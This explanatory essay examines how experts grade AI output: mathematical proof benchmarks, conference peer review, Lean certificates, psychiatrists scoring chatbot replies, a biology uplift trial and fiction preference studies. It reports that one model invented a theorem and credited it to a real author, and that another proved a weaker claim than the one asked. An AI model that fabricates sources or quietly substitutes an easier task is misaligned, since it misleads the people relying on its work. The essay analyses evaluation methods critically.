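The editors' summaries show every recommendation the referees made for 24 of the 39 proofs. The referees chose the same category for 22 of these (92%). Half of the 24 were clear rejections, so some agreement was likely by chance. If two referees had picked categories at random in the proportions found in these 24 proofs, they would have agreed about 37% of the time, so kappa is roughly 0.87. That is far higher than the agreement between physicians on HealthBench. Neither disagreement affected whether a proof passed, since one was between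 two passing categories and the other between two failing ones.

Depending on how they judged the other 15 proofs, the referees could have been unanimous on anywhere from 56% to 95% of the full set. The meeting may have raised agreement. Referees were told to make their own judgements and to ask each other only for mathematical clarification, but a referee who asked "Do you see why this step holds?" would still have shown colleagues where to look for a mistake.

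Many of the failures were also easy for a specialist to recognise. On problem 4, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro invented a theorem that was essentially the result it had to prove and attributed it to an earlier paper by the problem's author. All three referees noticed. On problems 1 and 8, Momus tried to prove false statements. Agreement about such proofs is weak evidence that referees would catch a subtle error.

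One of the rejected proofs for problem 5 contained a subtler error. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro cited a theorem as if it held everywhere, but it holds only almost everywhere, so it can fail on a negligible set of points. According to the summary, a non-specialist would have had trouble finding the mistake, but all three referees recommended rejection. This is some evidence of the referees' skill, though the number of similar errors they missed is unknown.

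This risk is greater for the proofs that passed. One referee considered Moonshot's answer to problem 6 technically flawless but warned that its tangled arguments were "quite difficult to check line-by-line". If one specialist misses an error because the writing is hard to follow, the others will probably miss it too, so a third referee may add little protection.

### How noisy peer review is

First Proof modelled its grading on journal peer review. AI developers sometimes cite peer review as an outside judgement, for example when a conference accepts a paper that an AI system wrote. Two experiments at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, measured how much acceptance decisions depend on who reviews the paper.

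In 2014, the organisers sent 166 submissions to two separate committees, which reached opposite decisions on about 26% of them. Each committee accepted a little under a quarter of the papers. Two committees that accepted 22.5% at random would have disagreed on about 35% (2 × 0.225 × 0.775), so kappa was about 0.26. One committee would have rejected more than half of the papers that the other accepted. When the organisers repeated the experiment in 2021 with 882 submissions, the committees disagreed on 23%.

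An acceptance is therefore weak evidence about any single paper. If a developer submits ten similar papers by an AI system and announces the two that were accepted, those acceptances may depend more on which reviewers were assigned than on the papers. To judge the result, readers need to know how many papers were submitted as well as how many were accepted.

NeurIPS reviewers and First Proof referees have different jobs, so the gap in their agreement doesn't show that mathematicians are better judges. A conference has limited space and must decide which of many sound papers are important enough to accept. First Proof asked its referees to put the most weight on correctness, which is easier to agree on than importance. Its referees also commented on novelty, but the four categories don't measure it.

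### The third batch

First Proof changed its scoring for the third batch, in October 2026. According to its *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026), referees scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately. A correct proof with missing citations no longer had to share a category with one that contained a small mathematical error.

*Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that two or three referees scored each proof on a scale from −1 to 1, and that a proof counted as correct if it scored at least 0.5. The negative scores were meant to encourage systems to give no answer rather than a wrong one. If a correct proof scores 1, a wrong one −1 and a blank 0, a system with probability p of being right can expect 2p − 1 points from answering, so it should answer only when it is more likely to be right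 than wrong. In the second batch, wrong answers carried no penalty. Anthropic's entry, a harness called Siege, left some problems blank.

An average score can hide disagreement. If the threshold applies to the average, a proof with scores of 1 and 0 from two referees just passes. A proof with scores of 1, 1 and −1 from three referees averages 0.33 and fails, even though two of them considered it completely correct. The editors of the second batch could investigate such a split before choosing a verdict.

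Thirty reviewers met at Carnegie Mellon University on 8 and 9 October to grade five systems, again without knowing which system had written each proof. First Proof (2026) reports that ProofCouncil solved nine of the ten problems for $1,888, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, used directly, solved seven for $36. Every problem was solved by at least one system. All the answers from Humanize, a harness built on Kimi K3, a model whose weights anyone can download, had major errors.

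Reviewers gave separate scores for citations and exposition, which a count of correct answers leaves out. They found the citations adequate in only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten proofs and seven of ProofCouncil's. A third of ProofCouncil's answers received a negative average score for exposition. A mathematician who wanted to use one of these proofs might have to rewrite it and trace its sources first.

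First Proof says that ProofCouncil and the OpenAI model each solved two more problems than in the second batch. The published verdicts for OpenAI match this, rising from five to seven. The claim also implies that ProofCouncil had seven passes in June, but the published verdicts show six passes and one problem with no answer. The organisers seem to have counted the missing answer as a likely success.

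The improvement is hard to interpret because the third batch had new problems, with human proofs of up to 12 pages instead of eight, as well as new scoring and a new grading session. Ten problems are also a small sample, so one wrong verdict moves the score by ten percentage points. Even if every verdict is right, a system that solves seven out of ten could have a true success rate of about 35% to 93% on similar problems.

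OpenAI and Anthropic again made unrestricted donations, and this time both had supplied a system. Further support came from Google.org, two private funds and DARPA, the American defence research agency.

### Replacing the referees with software

Meetings of 30 specialists are hard to arrange, so researchers would like software to do more of the checking. In *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026) used the second batch's referee reports to test whether an AI model can find the mistakes the referees found. Mohammed Abouzaid, one of First Proof's editors, is a co-author.

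Their benchmark, FirstProofGradingBench, contains only 16 of the 39 proofs. On the organisers' advice, they first dropped all the proofs from one error-prone system, almost certainly Momus. Dropping Momus's proofs would leave 29. They then kept a proof only if every referee had called it essentially flawless or every referee had asked for major revisions. This rule excluded proofs on which the referees split and proofs for which they all recommended minor revisions.

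Barkallah and colleagues were left with 13 flawed proofs and three correct ones. Without Momus, exactly 13 proofs had an editors' verdict of major revisions or rejection, so the researchers apparently treated a rejection as at least as bad as major revisions. If so, no referee had wanted to pass any of those 13, which is further evidence that the referees agreed about failures. Of the other 13 proofs that the researchers removed, 11 had an overall verdict of minor revisions, and the editors had called two essentially flawless.

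The selection gives the benchmark clearer labels but makes it less like real grading, because it leaves out the proofs near the pass mark. Those proofs are the hardest to judge, and an automated grader's mistakes on them would most affect a system's score. Only 3 of the 16 proofs are correct, so the benchmark is also a weak measure of how often a grader rejects correct proofs. A program that rejected every proof would be right on 13 of the 16, or 81%.

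For this reason, Barkallah and colleagues measured whether a grader finds particular errors. GPT-5.5 read the referee reports and listed 24 distinct mistakes, each tied to a passage in a proof. The researchers then compared two ways of checking the proofs with GPT-5.5. In the simpler method, the model read the whole proof and listed its errors. In the other, it first rewrote the proof as small modules, each with its own assumptions, conclusion and argument, and then checked them one at a time.

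In a single run, the modular method found 66% of the errors that the referees had found and the simpler one 54%, a difference of about three errors out of 24. About three-quarters of the errors that each method reported matched one the referees had found. Barkallah and colleagues treat the rest as false alarms, assuming that the referees found every error. But a referee who finds a fatal flaw early has little reason to check the rest of the paper as carefully, so some of the false alarms may be real errors. The same model, GPT-5.5, compiled the list of referees' findings, searched for errors and decided which of its reports matched the list.

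A model that solves problems well may still grade solutions poorly. Barkallah and colleagues cite research in which Gemini Deep Think, Google's gold-medal system, was only 50% accurate at grading Olympiad proofs.

A developer's automated verifier can also give much higher scores than outside referees do. Human referees passed UCLA's Moonshot harness on five of the ten problems in the second batch. Jiang and colleagues, many of whom had worked on Moonshot, later built a harness called Ansatz, which passed all ten by their own criterion. Nine of these passes were complete proofs that an AI verifier had accepted, and the tenth was a partial result. The passes include problem 4, on which the referees had rejected all four official attempts.

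Ansatz may really be much better, since the researchers let it keep searching, while the official test allowed only a single run. Jiang and colleagues say that their results differ from expert validation. Until referees read the proofs under the same rules, we can't tell how much of the gap between five and ten comes from better mathematics and how much from a more lenient judge.

### What a Lean certificate settles

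Software can check some proofs conclusively. Lean is a programming language in which a mathematician or an AI model can write a theorem and its proof precisely enough for a program to check every step. If the program accepts the file, the conclusion follows from the definitions and assumptions in it, unless the checker has a fault, which is very unlikely. The result doesn't depend on who wrote the proof, how confident it sounds or whether human graders are tired.

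Such a check would have stopped several of the second batch's failures. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro could not have relied on an invented theorem for problem 4, because Lean requires a proof of every result that the argument uses. The author can get around this requirement by leaving a placeholder where a proof should be, or by declaring the missing result to be an extra assumption. Both are easy to find, because software can search for placeholders and list every assumption behind a theorem.

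It is harder to check whether the Lean theorem means the same as the original problem. For example, in Lean's natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on), subtracting 3 from 2 gives 0, because there are no negative numbers. A careless translation that involves subtraction can therefore turn a difficult claim into a trivial one, or a false claim into a true one. Lean would then correctly accept a proof of a different claim from the one in the original problem.

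Jiang and colleagues list other translation errors: changing which objects the theorem covers, adding an assumption, omitting a case or weakening the conclusion. Moonshot made a mistake of this kind in ordinary prose when it answered problem 4 with a weaker theorem than requested. If it had written that proof in Lean, a valid certificate would not have revealed the mistake. An expert still has to compare the formal statement with the problem and check the definitions it depends on.

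This is much less work than checking a long proof, but it becomes a bottleneck with thousands of theorems. The website Left to Solve invites people to point AI agents at 45,232 open problems and checks their proofs by machine. Number 10's *Left to Solve AI Math Claims Face Verification Concerns* (2026), a critical blog post, notes that media coverage on 1 December repeated the site's figure of 2,616 solved problems. By then, many of the accepted proofs had already been classified as addressing the wrong question, and thousands more results needed further review. The post gives no error rate, so the number of real solutions is unclear.

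Most research mathematics is also difficult to write in Lean. Barkallah and colleagues point out that libraries of formal mathematics lack many of the concepts used in modern research, and that translating a research result can take experts months or years even with AI assistance. When OpenAI released hundreds of mathematical manuscripts by an AI model in October 2026, 42% of the proofs had no formal version, according to *معايير الرياضيات تتجاوز حلول الذكاء الاصطناعي الحالية*, an article on the Arabic news site Elbadil. The article also reports that researchers found two discrepancies between the written explanation and the Lean code for a result about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow.

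Some problems have no single formal statement to check. Problem 9 in First Proof's second batch asked for a combinatorial interpretation of certain coefficients, meaning a description of something that the coefficients count. Three systems gave different interpretations, and all three passed. Lean could confirm that each formula produces the right numbers. But the referees also considered how natural each interpretation was, and found two slightly unnatural and the other simple but a bit contrived. A formula that restated the definition in a roundabout way might also produce the right numbers, and only a mathematician could tell that it explained nothing.

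A certificate also can't confirm a developer's description of what a theorem achieves. OpenAI claimed results on Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics behind particle physics, and asked a group of outside experts to examine them. *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, a highly critical blog post, reports that the group mainly checked whether the Lean code matched the claims in prose. OpenAI had described a related result as a completion of the Standard Model, the accepted theory of particles and forces. The post's author, who had looked through the material quickly and not reviewed it in full, objects that the construction has no Higgs field, which the Standard Model needs to give particles their mass. Lean can't settle that objection because it is about physics.

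## Grading where there is no ground truth

Much of what experts grade has no correct answer, or none that anyone can find out. A mathematical proof, by contrast, is either valid or not, even if only a few people can check it.

Experts sometimes hold different standards. Suppose a chatbot gives a depressed user sensible advice and recommends a therapist, but never mentions that it is an AI. One psychiatrist may pass the reply and another may fail it, even though they agree on every fact about it.

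Sometimes the test that would settle a question is too dangerous to run. For example, biologists may disagree about whether a model's answer would help someone make a pathogen, and the test would be to have a person try to make it using that answer.

The outcome can also come too late. Researchers may need ten years to see whether a paper mattered.

Even an outcome that arrives quickly may not show which reply was better, because nobody can observe what the other reply would have led to. A user who books a doctor's appointment after reading a chatbot's reply might have booked it anyway. A randomised trial can estimate the average effects of two replies across many users, but it can't show which reply would have been better for that user.

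### Three psychiatrists and 360 replies

In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three certified psychiatrists to grade 360 chatbot replies to invented messages about mental health. The messages varied in how serious the problem was and how openly the writer described it. GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2 each wrote 90 replies, and the psychiatrists didn't know which model had written each one.

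After a 90-minute calibration session, each psychiatrist scored every reply from 1 (worst) to 5 (best) on eight factors. The table gives the single-rater intraclass correlation (ICC), which counts differences in strictness as disagreement, and each psychiatrist's average score.

| Factor | ICC | Psychiatrist A | Psychiatrist B | Psychiatrist C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.09 | 3.82 | 3.54 | 2.13 |
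| Likelihood of harm | 0.16 | 4.33 | 3.96 | 4.78 |
| Severity of harm | 0.19 | 4.32 | 3.94 | 4.73 |
| Correctness | 0.20 | 4.28 | 3.78 | 3.79 |
| Empathy | 0.20 | 4.19 | 3.65 | 2.94 |
| Relevance | 0.26 | 4.42 | 3.76 | 3.69 |
| Practical next steps | 0.27 | 4.20 | 3.73 | 3.51 |
| Active listening | 0.30 | 3.94 | 3.72 | 3.54 |

Averaging all three psychiatrists' scores would raise the reliabilities to between 0.22 and 0.56. The psychiatrists agreed least on boundaries, or how clearly a reply explains the AI's limits and recommends professional help. Psychiatrist C gave 332 of the 360 replies a 2 on this factor, while A's scores ranged from 3 to 5.

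Krippendorff's alpha for boundaries was negative (−0.20) because psychiatrist C scored nearly everything well below the other two. Jafari and colleagues take the negative value to mean that when one psychiatrist scored a reply high, the others scored it low. But the ICC was slightly positive, which implies that the scores tended weakly to rise and fall together.

The researchers compared topics by averaging how far the three scores for a reply were from their mean. If two psychiatrists give a 4 and the third gives a 3, the average distance is 0.44. The average was 0.60 for replies about suicidal thoughts, 0.57 for self-harm and 0.46 for ADHD. Jafari and colleagues conclude that experts disagreed most where safety mattered most, although disagreement was slightly higher for hallucinations than for suicidal thoughts (0.602 against 0.598). The gap between suicidal thoughts and ADHD is statistically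 significant (p = 0.022), but these topics come from opposite ends of a list of ten, and comparing extremes makes a chance difference look more convincing. The gap is also only 0.14 points on a five-point scale.

The researchers then interviewed each psychiatrist for 45 to 60 minutes. A first asked whether a reply could hurt someone. B cared most about whether the user would seek help, and worried that a safe but cold reply would make the person close the chat. C emphasised the user's culture and circumstances, which a chatbot can't see, and gave high marks for boundaries only if the reply explicitly reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional. A required only that the reply suggest professional help and not claim to be therapy.

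Jafari and colleagues conclude that the psychiatrists disagreed because they worked from different clinical frameworks, and that this was not measurement error.

### Telling different standards from error

The claim is plausible for boundaries. C applied a clear rule almost without exception, and random error doesn't produce 332 identical scores.

But an ambiguous rubric can also produce a consistent gap. Here, a 2 meant "No disclaimer; oversteps into diagnosis or treatment plans", while a 4 required a clear statement of the AI's role and a recommendation of professional care where needed. A reply that has no disclaimer, doesn't overstep and recommends a doctor fits neither description. C apparently scored on the missing disclaimer and A on the recommendation, so they may have disagreed partly about which half of a description to apply.

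The harm scores weaken another of the paper's arguments. C gave high scores for severity and likelihood of harm, but a 5 on the paper's rubric means no foreseeable harm, so C rated the replies as safer than A and B did. Jafari and colleagues cite the same scores as evidence that C saw the replies as both less adequate and more harmful, which would suggest a single strict outlook.

Missing information may also cause some of the disagreement. B told the interviewers that a grader has to imagine who will receive the reply, and that two graders may imagine different people. The HealthBench physicians disagreed more often because of missing context. Adding the patient's age and history to the message could reduce such disagreement without changing anyone's standards.

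Several further observations would help separate the explanations:

| Check | Result if the cause is error | Result if the cause is different standards |
|---|---|---|
| Each psychiatrist grades some replies again weeks later | Many scores change | Most scores stay the same |
| The rubric scores disclaimers and overstepping separately | The gap mostly disappears | The psychiatrists still disagree about how much a missing disclaimer matters |
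| Each psychiatrist writes down a standard, and someone else uses it to predict scores on new replies | The predictions are little better than guesses | The predictions are mostly right |
| Several psychiatrists from each framework grade the same replies | People who share a framework agree no more than others | People who share a framework agree more |

A psychiatrist who misread the rubric might misread it the same way a month later, so regrading alone could miss the mistake. The study includes none of these checks. Each psychiatrist rated each reply once, and only one person represented each framework, so a framework's effect can't be separated from that person's habits.

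The interviews can't fill this gap, because people can find good reasons for a score after they have given it. In *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026) tried to make a language model reproduce the scores that nine experts had given to business proposals. They adjusted the model using each expert's professional background, then added the expert's account of the criteria. Adding the criteria made the model less accurate for seven of the nine experts and more accurate for only one. The experts had written these accounts after scoring, and Lin and colleagues suggest that some may have been rationalisations. The small model or the method of adjusting it could also be at fault, since the model reproduced at most 39% of any expert's scores even without the criteria.

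The evidence that graders apply different standards is therefore strongest for boundaries, though a better rubric might still narrow the gap there. For the other seven factors, nobody knows how much of the disagreement comes from different standards, missing context or noise.

### Answers that are too dangerous to test

Biologists who assess whether a model could help someone cause harm usually have only its written answers as evidence. They can check the facts in an answer against the literature, but they also have to predict whether a person with little training could use it. An expert may not notice a missing explanation that would stop a beginner.

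*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a laboratory trial that tested part of this prediction. Of 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, 77 were randomly assigned to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet only. Over eight weeks, participants worked alone on five tasks that resemble steps in making a virus.

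Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed the core sequence of three tasks. The comparison is useful because the internet group provides an estimate of what would have happened without AI, which no single participant could provide.

With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. If five people succeed without AI, about 13 would have to succeed with it for the difference to be statistically significant. The results are compatible with AI cutting the success rate to a quarter or multiplying it by 2.6. Some results suggested a modest benefit. The AI group had a higher success rate on four of the five tasks, including growing cells (69% against 55%, p = 0.059). After seeing the results, the researchers decided to pool all the tasks, and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range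 of 0.7 to 2.6.

Experts misjudged how hard the work would be. In a separate survey, specialists and experienced forecasters predicted that 12% would complete the core sequence without AI and 27% with it. Growing cells, however, turned out to be easier than expected, even though it depends on skills that people normally learn from a mentor. The experts were forecasting how people would perform, not grading a model's answers, but grading how dangerous an answer is requires the same kind of forecast.

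The trial can't replace expert grading. It tested models from mid-2025, took two months of laboratory time and appeared in February 2026, whereas experts can read a new model's answers within days. The researchers also provided the laboratory and materials, simplified some of the work and tested only beginners. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst-case estimate, partly because people may get better at using AI and future tools may be easier to use.

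Expert grading can't replace the trial either. An answer may be accurate and complete, but a beginner may never ask the question that produces it, or may not recognise a wrong answer among the right ones. An expert who read only the models' best answers would have missed two results from the trial: people who used AI more were not significantly more successful at growing cells, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

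### Research without a right answer

In open-ended research, the value of a result may depend on work that nobody has done yet. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) therefore chose graders who had already spent months on the same question. They gave an AI agent the central question from each of two unpublished NeurIPS submissions and asked the researchers who wrote each paper to review the agent's output. One question concerned the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect that a table of data differs from the data a model was built for.

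The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days for each question, $3,000 to spend on the model, and additional computing power for experiments. The authors rejected both papers, giving one 2 out of 6 and the other 1. They rated their confidence in these verdicts at 4 and 5 out of 5.

Outsiders can verify some of the reasons. Both papers exceeded the conference's nine-page limit, which would have meant automatic rejection. In the paper on data tables, the agent tried a few methods without success and concluded that no method of that kind could work, which doesn't follow. The authors also objected to hand-picked or artificial test data. AI reviewers that the agent consulted raised many of the same problems.

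The authors' score of 2 out of 4 for the significance of each paper is harder to check. They knew that an AI had written the papers, and they might have preferred their own approach to the question. The reviewers were also co-authors of the evaluation. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that the grading was not blinded and had no objective ground truth. However, the authors found the agent's first ideas reasonable and similar to their own early ones, so they don't seem to have rejected its work simply for being different.

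A larger gap is that Kirgis and colleagues graded no human attempts under the same conditions. A researcher with six days might also have scored 1 or 2. They recognise this problem in the agent's own AI reviewer, which never recommended acceptance. Because both papers were bad, nobody can tell whether that reviewer recognised poor work or would have rejected any paper, and the human scores leave the same doubt about the human graders.

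The researchers repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol and found similar failures, but they report no score from the original author for that attempt. The two rejections are good evidence that these papers had serious faults, but they don't show how the authors would have scored a competent paper that took an approach they disliked.

### Expert and lay readers of fiction

In fiction, the choice of graders can reverse the result. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) had AI models and graduates of creative writing programmes imitate 50 well-known authors in passages of up to 450 words. Readers chose the better of two unlabelled passages, one human and one AI. The readers were 28 graduates of writing programmes and 516 college-educated members of the public.

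When the models were given only a prompt and some examples, the published odds ratios imply that the trained writers chose the AI passage for quality about 27% of the time, compared with about 57% for the general readers. Agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.41 among the trained writers and 0.08 among the general readers. The general readers' tastes varied so much that one reader's choice hardly predicted another's, but as a group they clearly leaned towards the AI.

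The trained writers' higher agreement doesn't make them right. They had learned to write in similar programmes. They had also written the human passages, and although nobody judged their own, they were comparing their colleagues' work with a machine's.

The researchers then trained a separate version of ChatGPT on the complete works of each of 30 authors. Now both groups preferred the AI passages for quality, the trained writers 58% of the time and the general readers 70%. Software that had identified 97% of the earlier AI passages identified only 3% of the new ones.

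The trained writers may have disliked the clichés in the earlier passages, or they may have recognised AI writing and marked it down, as readers often do when a text is labelled as AI-written. Clichés accounted for only 16% of the link between how detectable a passage was and how much the trained writers disliked it.

*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) reports a similar reversal. When the AI had only a prompt, experts preferred the human text in 82.7% of quality comparisons, 38.7 percentage points more often than lay readers. After the AI was trained on an author's books, the gap between the groups shrank to 6.7 points and both preferred the AI's text. These figures count majority votes, which exaggerate a moderate preference. If three readers each independently have a 73% chance of preferring the human text, the majority will prefer it 82% of the time.

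Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025), in *The Reader is the Metric*, studied what different readers value in stories. They combined five datasets, covering 1,471 stories and 101 readers in total, and measured 17 features of each story, such as sentence length and changes in mood. For each reader, they built a statistical model that predicted the reader's preferences from these features. When they sorted the models into two groups without using any information about the readers, most lay readers fell into one group and most experts into the other. The lay readers' preferences depended more on readability and sentence structure, and the experts' more on themes, rhythm and emotional range.

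This is evidence that the groups apply different standards, but the experts and lay readers came from different datasets and had read different stories, which may be why the models differed. Chakrabarty and colleagues avoided this problem by showing both groups the same kinds of pairs.

A publisher that wants to know what will sell has reason to ask general readers, while a literary magazine has reason to ask critics. Both need to know which kind of reader an evaluation used, and a report that only states that "readers preferred the AI" leaves this out.

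### Voting and discussion

When experts disagree, an organiser can take a vote or have them discuss the item until they agree. *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards* (Krause, Gulshan and colleagues, 2017), an early study of medical AI, compared the two methods. Three retinal specialists graded photographs for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina caused by diabetes. They first worked alone, then discussed every photograph they had disagreed on.

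Each specialist alone caught between 74% and 82% of the cases of moderate or worse disease identified in the final consensus. A majority vote caught 88%, and the specialists identified the remaining 12% only through discussion. A vote misses a tiny lesion that only one specialist notices, but in a discussion she can point it out to the others.

In the discussions, the specialists corrected errors such as mistaking dust on the lens for a lesion. They also agreed on more precise definitions for photographs that fell between two grades. They chose these definitions, and another group might have put the border between moderate and severe disease somewhere else.

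Because the consensus served as the answer key, the 88% is how often the vote matched the specialists' later opinion, and any mistake that all three shared stayed in the key. Discussion therefore shows what a panel concludes after sharing its evidence, but not whether that conclusion is right. A vote shows only what most of the panel thought beforehand, though it is cheaper and keeps a persuasive colleague from influencing the others.

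Jafari and colleagues argue that discussion wouldn't have resolved the psychiatrists' disagreement, because one of them would have had to abandon a defensible clinical philosophy. That may be true of their disagreement over how much a disclaimer matters. But discussion could also have shown the three that they were reading the rubric differently, as the eye specialists learned when they found that one of their definitions varied. An organiser can record why each expert changed a score, which helps distinguish experts who had missed something from those who gave in.

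### Smaller questions and fixed standards

An organiser can also split a verdict into claims that are easier to check. For the disputed chatbot replies, graders could check whether each reply states that it comes from an AI and whether it recommends professional help. Experts would probably agree on both points for nearly every reply.

Experts who split a verdict into separate questions would still have to decide how to combine the answers. Suppose a reply recommends seeing a doctor but has no disclaimer. A psychiatrist who allots three points to the recommendation and one to the disclaimer would score it 75%, while a colleague who reverses the points would score it 25%. Splitting the verdict shows what the reply contains and where the experts disagree, but the weights are still a matter of judgement.

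One of the fiction datasets that Marco and colleagues used has the same problem. Experts answered 14 yes-or-no questions about each story's creativity, and Marco and colleagues counted the positive answers. This gives every question equal weight, which few critics would accept. A story might also pass all 14 and still be dull, because smaller questions can miss a quality of the whole.

Fixing the standard in advance prevents organisers from choosing one that suits the results. Hong and colleagues registered their main measure of success before the trial, and the staff who assessed the samples didn't know which participants had used AI. One threshold proved unrealistic. The researchers lowered it after the trial but before learning who was in which group, so they couldn't have chosen the new one to favour either group.

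An evaluation of chatbots could likewise require an explicit disclaimer from the start. The psychiatrists would then agree much more often, but this would show only that they could apply the rule, not whether the rule helps patients. Jafari and colleagues point out that strict disclaimers may drive away people who have no other support, while looser ones may leave users confused about what the chatbot is.

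### Whether disagreement is information

An organiser can publish disagreement instead of removing it. The three psychiatrists' scores for boundaries average 3.16, which describes none of their opinions well. Jafari and colleagues recommend asking experts to declare their framework before grading and publishing the scores under each framework. A crisis line could then look at the scores from psychiatrists whose priorities match its own.

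The argument for publishing each expert's scores separately is that averaging them hides a choice. If one psychiatrist insists on disclaimers and two don't, a developer who trains a model on the average has mostly sided with the two. Separate scores let others see that choice and object to it. Jafari and colleagues also suggest using disagreement as a warning, so that a system behaves more cautiously or calls in a person on topics where experts diverge.

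However, much disagreement is just error. Two eye specialists may grade the same image differently because one of them overlooked a lesion. If organisers preserve every dissenting grade as a viewpoint, they also preserve the grades of people who were tired, careless or choosing at random. Disagreement also doesn't reveal mistakes that all the experts share.

Publishing the spread of grades shows how much these experts differed, but not why. It also doesn't show how common each view is in the profession, because three psychiatrists trained in the United States are far too few to estimate that. A developer must still decide how its chatbot should answer a user whose circumstances are unknown.

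Disagreement between experts is more likely to be informative when they have the same facts, read the rubric the same way and repeat their verdicts on another day. Organisers can check this at modest cost by having each expert regrade a few dozen items and discuss the disputed ones. Until they do, a published spread of scores may mix professional convictions with mistakes, and a reader who picks the scores that match her own priorities may be picking mistakes too.
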